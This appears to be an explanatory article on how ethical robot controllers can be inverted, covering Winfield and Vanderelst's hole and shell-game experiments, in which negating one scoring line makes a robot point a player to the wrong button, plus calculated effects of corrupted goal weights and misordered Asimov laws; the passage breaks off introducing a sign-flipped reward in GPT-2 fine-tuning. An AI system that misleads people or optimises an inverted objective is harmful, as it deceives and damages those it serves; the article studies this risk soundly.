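# How easily ethical robot controllers can be inverted into harmful ones

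## Robots that choose their actions by an ethical rule

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose own behaviour follows ethical rules. It is smaller than the related field of robot ethics, which deals with how people ought to design, sell and use robots. Most machine ethics is theory, but a few laboratories have built robots that predict how their possible next actions would affect a person nearby and choose among them by a rule about that person's welfare. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) changed a single line of one such robot's program, which made it compete with or mislead the person it had been helping.

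### Four kinds of ethical agent

The field usually sorts machines by a scheme that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006 and restated with everyday examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cash machine that checks the account and caps the daily withdrawal, and a device that warns a pilot when the ground is close. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles or rules of conduct to the situation at hand. A full ethical agent does this too, but also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Adult humans are the only clear examples.

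Winfield illustrates the categories with knives in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), a post on the robotics news site Robohub. He puts an ordinary knife in the first category, since people can use it to chop food or to kill, and the blunt plastic knife from an airline meal in the second. The plastic knife's shape makes it safe, but it contains no representation of harm. A robot that halts whenever someone steps in front of it also belongs in the second category. An explicit agent contains some representation of harm to a person and a rule that uses it. In Moor's phrase, such a machine acts from ethics, and not merely according to ethics.

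The border between implicit and explicit ethical agents is less firm than the scheme suggests. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, hold that a machine is still only an implicit agent if it is given a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and computes the action with the best number. In their view, explicit agency requires autonomy, and the sign of autonomy is that nobody can guarantee in advance that the agent will always pick the ethical action. A robot with a short, fixed rule would probably fail that test.

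Winfield says that a robot that simulates the consequences of each possible action and then chooses by a rule is reasoning about ethics, if only just. He also calls his robot an "ethical zombie", because hard-coded rules compel its decisions and it cannot justify them afterwards. Which label is right matters little for inversion, because either way the program estimates how badly things will go for the person and has a rule for what to do with that estimate.

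### A layer that looks ahead

Most robot controllers fit a three-level scheme. The top level sets goals, such as delivering a package to a certain room; the middle level turns goals into tasks, such as opening a door; and the bottom level turns tasks into movements. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) adds a fourth level, the ethical layer. The ordinary controller proposes several possible next actions, and the ethical layer simulates each one using models of the robot's controller, the human and the surroundings. It then gives each proposal a single number, the desirability value, based on the predicted outcomes for the robot and the human, and uses these values to select or block proposals.

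The part that runs the simulations is called the consequence engine. It uses a robot simulator, a tool developers have long used to test code before loading it onto a real machine. The Bristol group's contribution was to keep the simulator running while the robot moved, so that the robot's controller could use the forecasts.

Vanderelst and Winfield concede that a designer could spread ethical decisions across a robot controller's existing levels instead of adding a separate layer, and that humans most likely make ethical decisions with the same machinery as all their other decisions. They prefer a separate layer for engineering reasons, as does Ronald Arkin, who proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots. Such a layer can act as a fail-safe by checking each behaviour just before the robot carries it out. Engineers can also inspect the layer, and even formally prove things about it,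 without analysing the whole robot.

The layer scores the outcomes of actions, so the robot's ethics are consequentialist. Winfield takes this approach because a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read the group's first paper, thought that because consequences matter in any plausible moral theory, the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, though nobody should say that it can find the right action all things considered.

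Winfield had written in an introductory book on robotics that robots cannot be ethical. By the time of Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013) he had changed his mind, and he credited his collaborator Michael Fisher with persuading him. He started from a design meant only for safety, in which an engine, as he put it on Robohub, tells the robot what not to do. The robot simulates its possible next actions, the engine inhibits the dangerous ones, and the normal controller chooses among the rest.

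A robot that only avoids unsafe actions of its own can stand still while a person walks into a hole in the pavement. If the simulation also covers her movements, the controller can predict harm that the robot did not cause and might prevent. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot both to injure a human and to let a human come to harm through inaction. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) makes a corresponding distinction among working systems. Most of the systems it surveyed were reactive and only vetoed or ranked the plans that an underlying system proposed. The Bristol work, by contrast, aimed to pull the robot away from its task for an ethical reason.

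Critics have replied that this is merely "safety plus", a wider version of ordinary safe behaviour. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, answer with the case of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into the hole. Her act keeps the child safe, but the intention behind it also makes it moral. They grant that robots have no intentions, but argue that designers do, and that an ethical robot embodies its designer's good intentions. This is a reasonable defence of the word "ethical", but it also implies that anyone who rewrites the robot's code can replace the designer's intentions with their own.

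### The robot and the hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, turned the pavement story into an experiment. They began with a worked example in which a robot and a human are near a hole and the robot has four possible moves. They scored the danger of each move to the robot and to the human as 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
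|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

The ethical rule has two branches. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human, regardless of its own safety. In the table, the human's scores differ, so the second branch applies and the robot moves ahead right, even though this gives the robot a score of 4 and another action would have given it a 0.

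The group built the physical version with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. The robot with the consequence engine was called A, for Asimov, and a second e-puck, H, stood in for the human. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres on a side, which A could locate through an overhead tracking system but H could not detect. H drove straight ahead and swerved if its infrared sensors detected an obstacle.

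The engine restarted twice a second from the robots' current positions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to follow about thirty possible actions for ten seconds each. The actions were points on a grid around the hole and the goal. One function scored each point by how well it helped A reach its goal. When the simulation showed another robot in imminent danger, a second, stronger function favoured points closer to that robot. The simulator was too demanding for an e-puck, so it ran on a laptop connected by WiFi.

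In the first trial, A was alone and the direct route to its goal led into the hole. It steered round the hole every time. In the second trial, H set off towards the hole. A began on its usual path, left it to intercept H as soon as the simulation showed H falling in, and then went on to its goal. It saved H in every run. The rescue depended on H's own obstacle avoidance, which made H turn aside when A approached. The simulation crudely assumed that H would keep going in a straight line at the same speed, but running a new one every half second corrected most of the error as the two robots drew closer.

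Winfield recalls in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) that the group by then wanted to report more than that the robot worked. They added a third robot, H2, to stand in for a second human, and started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times and both of them 3 times. In the other 14 runs it saved neither, although it had time to reach one. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, then turning towards the other and losing the time it needed. Winfield calls this dithering and, in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), traces it to the engine's constant re-running, which lets the decision change every half second. The same re-running had made A reliable when it had only one robot to rescue. Chance played a large part in the successes, because small differences in starting position and timing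 sometimes made one robot's danger show up first.

The group deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly to test a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide whom a robot saves first.

The experiment shows that a simple robot can run such a rule in real time and divert from its own task to protect another. Doing so on a street would be much harder. In the experiment, the researchers had told robot A where the hole was, and the "humans" were machines with two behaviours.

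### A question on the radio

Hardly any robots of this kind existed in 2017. In a paper that year, Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only two earlier efforts to equip robots with moral principles: their own laboratory's hole experiment, and the work of Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who had programmed a small humanoid to remind patients about their medicine. Arkin's governor had run only in simulation. Winfield and colleagues later counted five experimental demonstrations, all in constrained laboratory settings. One of the five was a robot that refused instructions likely to harm itself, which they admit may be only implicitly ethical. In 2025 Winfield wrote that no ethical robots were yet in use in the real world.

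People had worried about the hazards of ethical robots before, but not much about how they could be inverted into harmful ones. When Winfield asked in 2013 whether building ethical robots might open a Pandora's box, he was worried that people might come to think such robots deserved rights. Moor had pointed out that his lower categories of ethical agent have bad counterparts. In his terms, a personal computer that sends spam because of a virus is an implicit unethical agent. He did not describe an unethical counterpart to the explicit ethical agent.

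The presenter Justin Webb interviewed Winfield on the BBC's Today programme on 2 September 2014 (BBC, *Will there ever be an 'ethical robot'?*). His last question was whether being able to make an ethical robot meant that one could also make an unethical robot. In *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016), Winfield wrote that the answer was of course yes, but that at the time he had not realised quite how easy the change would be. By the time he wrote this, Vanderelst had devised an experiment that showed how easy it was, based on a shell game, the street swindle with a ball under a cup.

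### What counts as inversion

Inversion is a change that makes a controller seek the outcomes its designers built it to prevent. It is only one of the ways an ethical robot can go wrong.

When A dithered and both H-robots reached the hole, it failed to carry out a rule that still favoured rescue. Removing the protection is a different case. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), a revised version of their 2016 paper, considers a robot that must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and drops them if the check fails. Without those rules, the robot would carry on with its ordinary work. It would no longer save anyone from a hole, but it would have no tendency to put anyone in one.

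The worked example from 2014 shows why the test case must be chosen carefully. If the second branch of the rule is reversed, the robot takes an action with the most dangerous outcome for the human. Three of the four moves tie at 10, so the robot might stand still and the human would fall, as she would with no ethical layer or no robot there at all. An observer could not then tell whether the layer had been inverted or removed. The difference would show if she were in no danger until the robot moved, for example if she were walking along a line that misses the hole. A robot without the layer would let her pass safely. The inverted robot would compare some thirty simulated moves and, if one of them would make her swerve into the hole, select it. The near-collision that turned H away from danger could equally turn her towards it. Winfield, Blum and Liu ran no such trial, but their table and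 rule are enough to work out the result.

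## The experiment in which one line of code was changed

In the shell game, a swindler shuffles cups and takes bets on which one hides the ball. Vanderelst and Winfield ask their readers to imagine playing it with a robot assistant, Walter, whose X-ray vision finds the ball. Walter points out the correct cup and stops the player from choosing a wrong one. Unlike the person in the hole experiment, the player may come to no harm if Walter does nothing, because a guess is sometimes correct.

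Walter needs several abilities to provide even this small service. It has to predict how the game will end for the player and for itself, including the effect of its own gestures, since a player who sees it point at a cup will probably choose that cup. It also has to represent what the player wants, at least that winning money is good and losing it is bad. The laboratory version had all of these abilities in a much simpler form.

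### Two robots and two buttons

Vanderelst and Winfield used two NAOs, humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall. The group had by then moved on from the wheeled e-pucks of the hole experiment. In *Towards ethical robots*, Winfield (2015) explained that they had switched because they were essentially studying how robots and people interact, and a NAO can speak and gesture. The NAO has almost nothing in common with the e-puck, so Vanderelst rebuilt the consequence engine from scratch. In the first NAO trials, the ethical robot did not use its voice or arms. It walked into the other robot's path, and the other robot halted. In the shell game, it could also point.

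The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres. The blue NAO robot was the assistant and carried the ethical layer. The red NAO, the player, stood in for the human. There were no cups, ball or swindler. Two marked positions on the floor, L and R, were the buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. Vanderelst and Winfield assumed a reward for pressing the correct button and a penalty for pressing the wrong one, whichever robot pressed it, but the robots didn't actually receive either.

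Both robots wore clip-on helmets with reflective beads. A system of four overhead cameras tracked the beads 30 times a second and sent their positions to the desktop computer that controlled the experiment.

Each trial began with both robots walking to their starting positions. According to Winfield's 2016 post on Robohub, the assistant stood at the top of the arena, between the two buttons. The experimenters then picked the correct button and told the assistant which it was, which took the place of Walter's X-ray vision. They also picked a button for the player, sometimes the wrong one. The player walked towards its button unless the assistant pointed to the other button or blocked its path. The assistant had no initial destination and stayed where it was until the ethical layer, which ran about once a second, gave it a different command.

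### Five actions and five forecasts

The ethical layer has three modules that run in sequence. The first, the generation module, lists what the assistant could do next. In the hole experiment, the list had about thirty entries, all places to drive to. Here it has five: do nothing, walk to L, walk to R, point to L and point to R.

The prediction module then works out how each action would end. It first identifies the player's destination by measuring the angle between the player's direction of movement and the direction to each button, then choosing the button with the smaller angle. For each of the five actions, it extends both robots' paths at their estimated speeds. If the paths would bring the robots within 0.5 metres of each other, it predicts that both stop there, because their obstacle-avoidance routines would stop them. Otherwise, it predicts that each robot reaches its destination.

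Pointing doesn't move the player directly, so the module relies on the assumption that the player will take any button the assistant points to as the correct one, abandon its current target and go there. As an account of human behaviour, this requires a lot of trust, but it held in the arena because the player's program made it change course whenever the assistant pointed to the other button.

The forecast for each action consists of the final x and y coordinates of the player and the assistant. Money and preferences enter the calculation only at the next step, as a distance.

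### From a distance to a score

The evaluation module first gives each robot a value of its own for each forecast. The formula is the same for both:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the distance in metres between the robot's predicted final position and the wrong button. The curve is S-shaped and passes through one half when d is 0.25 metres. The factor of 10 sets how steeply it climbs.

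| Distance from the wrong button | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 m (on the button) | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.5 m | 0.92 |
| 1 m | 0.999 |
| 2 m | 1.000 |

High values are good, the reverse of the danger scores in the 2014 example. The curve flattens quickly. A robot one metre from the wrong button is already within a thousandth of the maximum, and moving another metre away barely raises the value.

The formula does not include the correct button, so it measures how well a robot has avoided the penalty but not whether it has won the reward. A player that presses the correct button and one that stops well short of it receive practically the same value, provided that both are far from the wrong button.

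The curve came from a companion experiment, in which Vanderelst and Winfield tested Asimov's three laws with two NAO robots in an arena of the same size. In that experiment, d was the distance from a dangerous place. They wrote that they had chosen the two constants arbitrarily and that other values gave qualitatively similar results.

At this point the module holds two values for each action, one for the player (q_human) and one for the assistant (q_robot). It has to turn them into a single desirability value, and this is the line of code that Vanderelst and Winfield changed:

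- Ethical robot: q = q_human
- Competitive robot: q = q_robot
- Aggressive robot: q = −q_human

The first rule counts only what happens to the player. The second counts only what happens to the assistant, so the 2016 preprint calls it egoistic. The third puts a minus sign in front of the player's value, so the worst outcome for the player gets the highest score. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test any intermediate rule, such as one that gives some weight to both the player and the assistant.

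Finally, the module subtracts the lowest of the five desirability values from the highest. If the difference exceeds a threshold of 0.2, the module makes the assistant carry out the highest-scoring action. Otherwise the layer does not intervene.

### A worked example

With some assumed distances, a reader can work out what each version of the robot should do. Suppose the buttons are 2 metres apart, the assistant stands midway between them, and the player starts far enough in front of the assistant to reach either button without coming within half a metre of it. Suppose also that if the assistant walks to a button, it gets there before the player. This last assumption is a reasonable guess, because in the companion experiment the ethical robot could walk at about 0.08 metres a second and the stand-in at only 0.03.

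When the player is heading for the wrong button and the assistant does nothing, the player arrives there and scores 0.08, while the assistant, still a metre away, scores 0.999. If the assistant points to the correct button, the forecast is that the player will turn round and finish 2 metres from the wrong one, scoring 1.000. If the assistant walks to the wrong button and stands on it, its own score falls to 0.08, but the player stops half a metre short and scores 0.92. The table gives the values for all five actions, first with the player heading for the wrong button and then with the player heading for the correct one.

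| Assistant's action | Player heading for wrong button: q_human | q_robot | Player heading for correct button: q_human | q_robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Walk to correct button | 0.08 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Walk to wrong button | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.000 | 0.08 |
| Point to correct button | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Point to wrong button | 0.08 | 0.999 | 0.08 | 0.999 |

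Under the ethical rule, only the q_human columns count. When the player is heading for the wrong button, pointing to the correct one scores highest, slightly above blocking the way. The gap between the highest and lowest values is 0.92, well over the threshold, so the assistant points to the correct button. When the player is already heading for the correct button, four of the five actions score about 1.000, and the rule excludes only pointing to the wrong button.

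Under the competitive rule only the q_robot columns count, and these are the same in both cases. Walking to the correct button scores highest, but it beats standing still by only about 0.0006. The assistant goes there because the correct button is the available position farthest from the wrong button.

The aggressive rule reverses the signs in the q_human columns. If the player is heading for the correct button, pointing to the wrong one scores −0.08 and every other action about −1.000, so the assistant misdirects the player. If the player is already heading for the wrong button, three actions tie at −0.08: doing nothing, walking to the correct button and pointing to the wrong one. The other two, pointing to the correct button and blocking the wrong one, now score lowest.

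The assumed distances matter little, since any spacing of more than about a metre between the buttons gives the same choices. The shape of the curve hardly matters either, because the layer chooses the highest-ranked action, and any formula that rises with distance ranks the actions in the same order.

### What the three robots did

Vanderelst and Winfield published the paths of three runs for each combination of robot version and starting choice, eighteen runs in all. The first row of the table below is a baseline that follows from the player's program, not one of their conditions.

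| Version | Player starts towards wrong button | Player starts towards correct button |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Player presses wrong button | Player presses correct button |
| Ethical | Assistant points to correct button; player switches and presses it | Assistant does nothing; player presses correct button |
| Competitive | Assistant goes to correct button; player presses wrong button | Assistant goes to correct button and blocks player |
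| Aggressive | Assistant does nothing; player presses wrong button | Assistant points to wrong button; player switches and presses it |

Winfield's post on Robohub, read literally, describes the competitive robot as heading for the wrong button when the player does. In the paper, the robot goes to the correct button whatever the player chooses. This matches the formula, which gives the competitive robot a bad score only at the wrong button.

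If these results held every time, a player who chose at random would win half of its games alone, all of them with the ethical assistant, and none with either of the altered assistants. With the competitive robot, the player would be penalized in half of the games, as often as it would be alone, and would get nothing in the other half because the assistant would be in the way. With the aggressive robot, the player would be penalized in every game.

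So only the aggressive robot is a clear case of inversion. It makes a player who was about to win lose instead, and gains nothing by doing so. A robot whose ethical layer had stopped working would have let that player win. The runs in which the player starts towards the wrong button are as ambiguous as the case of the hole, because the aggressive robot stands still, as a robot with no ethical layer would.

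The competitive robot harms the player as a side effect. Its rule doesn't refer to the player, and it would walk to the correct button in an empty arena, which makes it the weaker half of the demonstration. In the worked example, its forecast of the player's movements makes no difference to its choice, although Vanderelst and Winfield write that it combines its knowledge of the game with its prediction mechanism. An ordinary robot told to go to the correct button would have behaved the same way. The aggressive robot does depend on the forecasts, because it has to detect that the player is about to win and have some model of how the player responds to a gesture.

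The scores also don't measure the harm that the competitive robot does. When it blocks a player's way to the correct button, the player stops at least 1.5 metres from the wrong one and still scores 1.000. The ethical rule therefore also gives the assistant almost no reason to keep out of a winning player's way. In the worked example, blocking lowers the score by at most a few millionths of a point. A formula that also rewarded the player for reaching the correct button would have given a blocked player a lower score.

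### The lines that stayed the same

In Winfield's account on Robohub, almost all of the code was identical in the three versions, including the part that predicts the consequences of both robots' actions. The ethical version therefore already had most of the code needed to misdirect the player. Every second, it simulated pointing to the wrong button, predicted that the player would walk off and lose the game, and rejected that action by giving it a low score. The minus sign made the rejected action the preferred one.

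The design also put the robot's values in one place. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), the preprint of the companion paper, presents the layer's organisation as independent of the particular ethical rules in it, so the same layer could run a broad range of consequentialist ethics. One advantage it cites is that a robot could carry several versions of the layer for different circumstances or users. In the shell game, the robot's whole ethics fitted into one assignment statement. The evaluation rule in the companion experiment was somewhat longer because it had to rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own safety, which the shell game did not require.

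But the effect of the edit also depended on the threshold, which stayed the same. The published version of the companion work, by Vanderelst and Winfield, uses a stricter threshold, under which the best action's value must exceed the next best's by at least 0.2. They adopted it to stop noise from making the robot switch back and forth between actions of nearly equal value. In the shell game, the threshold instead applies to the difference between the best and worst actions, as it did in the companion preprint.

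The worked example comes out differently with the stricter threshold, which compares the best action with the next best instead of the worst. The competitive robot's best action leads by only 0.0006, so it stands still and the player wins whenever it chose correctly. The ethical robot also stands still, because pointing to the correct button scores just 0.08 higher than blocking the wrong one, and the player walks on to the wrong button. (If the robot could not reach that button in time to block it, pointing would lead by 0.92 and the robot would help.) The aggressive robot's best action leads by 0.92, so it still sends a winning player to the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield did not run this combination, and a designer who met it would presumably adjust the threshold. Still, the example shows that the robot's conduct depends on another short line of code besides the evaluation rule.

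### Ties and missing code

Vanderelst and Winfield give no rule for tied scores, although two of the six results depend on how ties are broken. When the player is heading for the correct button, the ethical robot gets the same value for doing nothing, pointing to the correct button and walking to the wrong one. When the player is heading for the wrong button, the aggressive robot has a three-way tie at −0.08. In both cases, the robot did nothing.

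The most likely explanation, which only the code could confirm, is the order in which the actions are listed. The text puts doing nothing first among the five actions and labels the two pointing gestures a4 and a5. A routine that returned the first of several tied maxima would pick doing nothing every time.

Vanderelst and Winfield explain part of the pattern differently, writing that the aggressive robot never walks to the correct button because its own gain does not motivate it. The formula supports only a weaker claim. Because the robot's own gain does not count, walking to the correct button scores no better than standing still, but the two score the same when the player is already on course to lose. With a different tie-breaking rule, the aggressive robot could have gone there.

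None of this changes who wins. Any of the ethical robot's three tied actions leaves the player free to press the correct button, and any of the aggressive robot's tied actions leaves the player heading for the wrong one. The missing rule affects how the robots look in the videos and plots more than it affects the finding.

The 2016 preprint has the placeholder "XXX" where it should link to the data, the program and the films. The 2018 version, which the university's repository lists as peer reviewed, has no statement about data or code. The companion paper's data and code are in a public archive, but that paper uses a different evaluation rule and threshold. Readers therefore have to take it on trust that the three versions of the program differed by a single line. The formulas make this easy to believe, since each version needs only a different right-hand side in the same equation.

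### How much eighteen runs can carry

Three runs per condition would be far too few to estimate how often a robot succeeds, and Vanderelst and Winfield do not offer such an estimate. They show paths with labels but do not report failure rates, reaction times or the other measures that a study of performance would need. Their main claim is that a small edit can turn this helpful robot into a harmful one, and a few clear cases are enough to show that. The program also has little room to vary, because noise in the tracking and the robots' gait can shift the scores only slightly, while the decisive gap for the aggressive robot is 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

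The experiment's conditions limit what it can show more than the number of runs does. No people took part. The player was a robot programmed to follow every gesture, so the runs tested whether the assistant would point to the wrong button, not whether anyone would believe it. Other experiments have tested whether people follow robots. The experimenters also gave the assistant the correct answer, and overhead cameras gave it both robots' positions, so it didn't have to do the hardest parts of Walter's job, seeing the ball and making sense of a crowded street. Winfield and colleagues likewise call the few existing ethical robots proofs of concept, far from practical use.

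The edit was easy in the sense that it changed only one line, and Vanderelst and Winfield knew which line because they had written the program. Anyone else would first have to get access to the code and find that line.

A more basic objection is that the outcome was known in advance. Vanderelst and Winfield call it "hardly surprising", because helping and harming rely on the same mechanisms. Winfield (2018) repeats the point in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* and describes the difference between the ethical and the aggressive robot as a simple negation. The formulas are enough to show, without a robot, that reversing the sign of the scores makes any controller that picks the highest-scoring action pick the lowest-scoring one instead.

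In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017) discusses the shell game as part of a review of robots that their makers have described as ethical. She argues that the programmers of such robots effectively determine their choices, and that the robots work only in very narrow settings. Like the critics who speak of "safety plus", she objects to the word "ethical". If she is right, Vanderelst and Winfield programmed one behaviour and then another, and nothing in the assistant turned from good to bad. The practical result is the same on her reading, because the robot still sends a person to the wrong button.

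The abstract of the 2018 paper claims much more than the runs can support. It states that building ethical robots inevitably makes unethical ones possible, and that the machinery an ethical robot needs can always be corrupted. The runs provide one example, a controller edited by its own designers and tested in one game. The word "always" has to rest on the argument about shared abilities, which also provides most of the support for the designers' later doubts about putting explicit ethics into safety-critical robots.

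Running the robots was still worthwhile, because simple rules had surprised this group before. In 2014, an e-puck dithered between two others. *An architecture for ethical robots* reports another surprise, from the companion experiment. Vanderelst and Winfield added a second stand-in, sent the two towards different dangerous places and left the ethical layer unaltered. They did not foresee that the robot would go for the slower one, which was farther from danger. A sensible rescuer would first stop whoever was closest to danger and then try to reach the other, but the layer chose the single action with the best total outcome and did not plan a second rescue. The shell game, with one player and two buttons, is simple enough to work through by hand, and apart from the ties the robots did what the arithmetic predicts. Vanderelst and Winfield did not try the minus sign in the harder setting with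 two people to protect.

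## What happens when goal weights are corrupted

The three evaluation rules in the shell game are special cases of one formula:

q = w_h × q_human + w_r × q_robot

The two w's are goal weights, which set how much each party's outcome counts. The ethical robot has the weights (1, 0), the competitive robot (0, 1) and the aggressive robot (−1, 0). Dennis and Fisher describe both of the Bristol group's consequence engines as using such weights. Each engine scores how close the human and the robot are to danger and how close the robot is to its goal, adds up the weighted scores, and picks the action with the highest total. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three of the countless possible settings, and someone who changes the weights, maliciously or by mistake, could produce any of them.

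### Between the three robots

The distances of the worked example (buttons 2 metres apart, the assistant midway) are enough to calculate what other weights would do. Suppose the player is heading for the wrong button. If the assistant points to the correct one, the player's score rises from 0.076 to 1.000. If the assistant walks to the correct button instead, the player's score stays at 0.076 and the assistant's own rises from 0.99945 to almost exactly 1. Pointing therefore wins whenever

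w_h × 0.924 > w_r × 0.00055

which means whenever w_h is more than about 0.0006 times w_r. A robot that counted its own outcome 1,600 times as heavily as the player's would still point to the correct button.

An equally small negative w_h is enough to make the assistant harmful. When the player is heading for the correct button, pointing to the wrong one lowers the player's score by 0.924, and the assistant forgoes the same 0.00055 it could have gained by walking. The assistant therefore misdirects the player once w_h falls below about −0.0006 times w_r. The table gives results for several settings. Vanderelst and Winfield ran only the ethical, competitive and aggressive ones, and the other results are calculated.

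| Weights (w_h, w_r) | Player heading for wrong button | Player heading for correct button |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), ethical | Points to correct button | Does nothing |
| (1, 1) | Points to correct button | Walks to correct button and blocks player |
| (0.001, 1) | Points to correct button | Walks to correct button and blocks player |
| (0, 1), competitive | Walks to correct button | Walks to correct button and blocks player |
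| (−0.001, 1) | Walks to correct button | Points to wrong button |
| (−1, 0), aggressive | Does nothing | Points to wrong button |
| (0, −1) | Walks to wrong button and blocks player | Walks to wrong button |
| (0.2, 0) | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Surprisingly, the robot in the second row, which gives both parties equal weight, gets in the way of a player who is about to win. Because the layer runs again every second, the robot could point the player to the correct button and then, once the player has turned round, go and stand there itself, all in one game. Blocking lowers the player's score by less than four millionths, so w_h would have to be at least 150 times w_r before the robot left a winning player alone. At a ratio of 0.0006, therefore, the robot helps only by keeping the player from the penalty.

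All of these ratios depend on the scoring curve, which is nearly flat a metre from the wrong button. The assistant can gain almost nothing for itself there, so even a tiny positive or negative weight on the player's outcome determines what it does. With the buttons 1.5 metres apart instead of 2, the ratio needed to help a losing player rises from 0.0006 to about 0.007. If the score were simply the distance in metres, the ratio would have to exceed 0.5, and the assistant would misdirect a winning player only if the ratio fell below a threshold between −0.5 and −0.67, depending on where the two would otherwise meet. A designer using a different scoring function would have to recalculate the switching points.

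The errors in the last two rows do not make the robot work against the player. A minus sign on the robot's own outcome makes it stand on the wrong button, where it takes the penalty and keeps the player from taking it too. The player would do better with this faulty robot than with no assistant. Setting the ethical robot's single weight to 0.2 leaves the ranking of its actions unchanged but shrinks the gap between the best and worst scores to 0.185. The layer requires a gap of 0.2 before it intervenes, so the robot would stand by in every game.

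### Asimov's laws in one score

A single fixed pair of weights cannot express a rule such as "obey orders unless a person would come to harm". *An architecture for ethical robots* varies the weights with the situation to try to follow Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third.

The layer scores the robot and the human by their distance from a dangerous place, using the same curve as the shell game, and combines the two scores as follows:

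- If the human has given no order and the predicted outcome leaves the human safe, q = q_human + q_robot.
- In all other cases, q = q_human.

The robot uses weights of (1, 1) when nobody needs anything from it and (1, 0) otherwise. "Safe" means a score above 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of about 36 centimetres or more from the danger.

The score has no separate term for obedience. An order replaces the robot's current destination and removes the robot's own safety from the score. If the human is in no danger, every action then scores the same, and the layer lets the robot carry out the order. The later journal version by Vanderelst and Winfield does score obedience, with +1 for carrying out an order and −1 for disregarding one. This makes the scoring easier to read, but it adds another plus or minus sign that a programmer could get wrong.

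Vanderelst and Winfield tested the rule in four experiments, all with the same program. Each experiment used two marked places, A and B, and a second NAO that again stood in for the human.

In the first experiment, the robot set out for B, which was dangerous, while the stand-in stood still and said nothing. The layer redirected the robot to A. In the second, the stand-in told the robot to go to B, and it went despite the danger. In the third, the stand-in walked towards A, now the dangerous place. The robot left its route to B to cut the stand-in off, ended up closer to the danger than the stand-in did, and then went on to B. The fourth repeated the third, except that the stand-in ordered the robot to B at the start. The robot stopped the stand-in before obeying. In a variant where B was dangerous and the stand-in was walking to a safe place, the robot obeyed at once.

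The same set-ups show what would follow from putting the laws in another order. Three laws can stand in six orders, and a strict reading of each gives these results:

| Order of priority | Ordered into danger (experiment 2) | Human heading for danger (3) | The same, with an order to go elsewhere (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, obedience, self | Obeys | Saves human | Saves human |
| Human, self, obedience | Refuses | Saves human | Saves human |
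| Obedience, human, self | Obeys | Saves human | Obeys; human reaches danger |
| Obedience, self, human | Obeys | Human reaches danger | Human reaches danger |
| Self, human, obedience | Refuses | Human reaches danger | Human reaches danger |
| Self, obedience, human | Refuses | Human reaches danger | Human reaches danger |

None of these orderings makes the robot look for ways to hurt anyone. The worst result in these set-ups is neglect, as if the robot had no first law, but the result could be worse in other situations. A robot that puts obedience first would carry out an order to hurt someone, so its behaviour depends on who gives the orders. A robot that puts its own safety first would hurt a person whenever that kept it safe. Unlike the aggressive robot, both would do harm as a means to something else.

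A mistake in the actual code might do less damage than the strict reading suggests. If a programmer swapped the human and the robot in the preprint's rule, the robot in the third experiment would still save the human, provided it could meet the human more than 36 centimetres from the danger. The robot would then count as safe, and the human's score would be added back into the sum. In the fourth experiment, the order would remove the human's score from the sum, and the robot would walk away.

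Experiment 1 has the same result under all six orderings of the three laws because only one law applies. A wrong ordering can be detected only when two laws conflict, so a tester has to create that conflict. The other three experiments each test a different pair of laws this way, and only Asimov's ordering passes all of them.

Software can also check exhaustively whether a program follows an ethical ranking. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a program that chose among flight plans for unmanned aircraft. Its developers used model checking, which explores every possible run of a program, to verify that ETHAN picked a plan violating an ethical principle only when every other plan was worse. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that many ethical theories, especially consequentialist ones, rank options this way and so allow the same kind of check. It uses Asimov's laws as a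 test case. However, the check only compares the program with a written ranking, so a program that follows a wrongly ordered ranking will still pass.

### A reward with the wrong sign

The best-documented accidental inversion happened in a language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive tone. Paid labellers read four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second model, the reward model, learned from their choices to give any continuation a score, r. Training then adjusted GPT-2 to produce text with higher scores.

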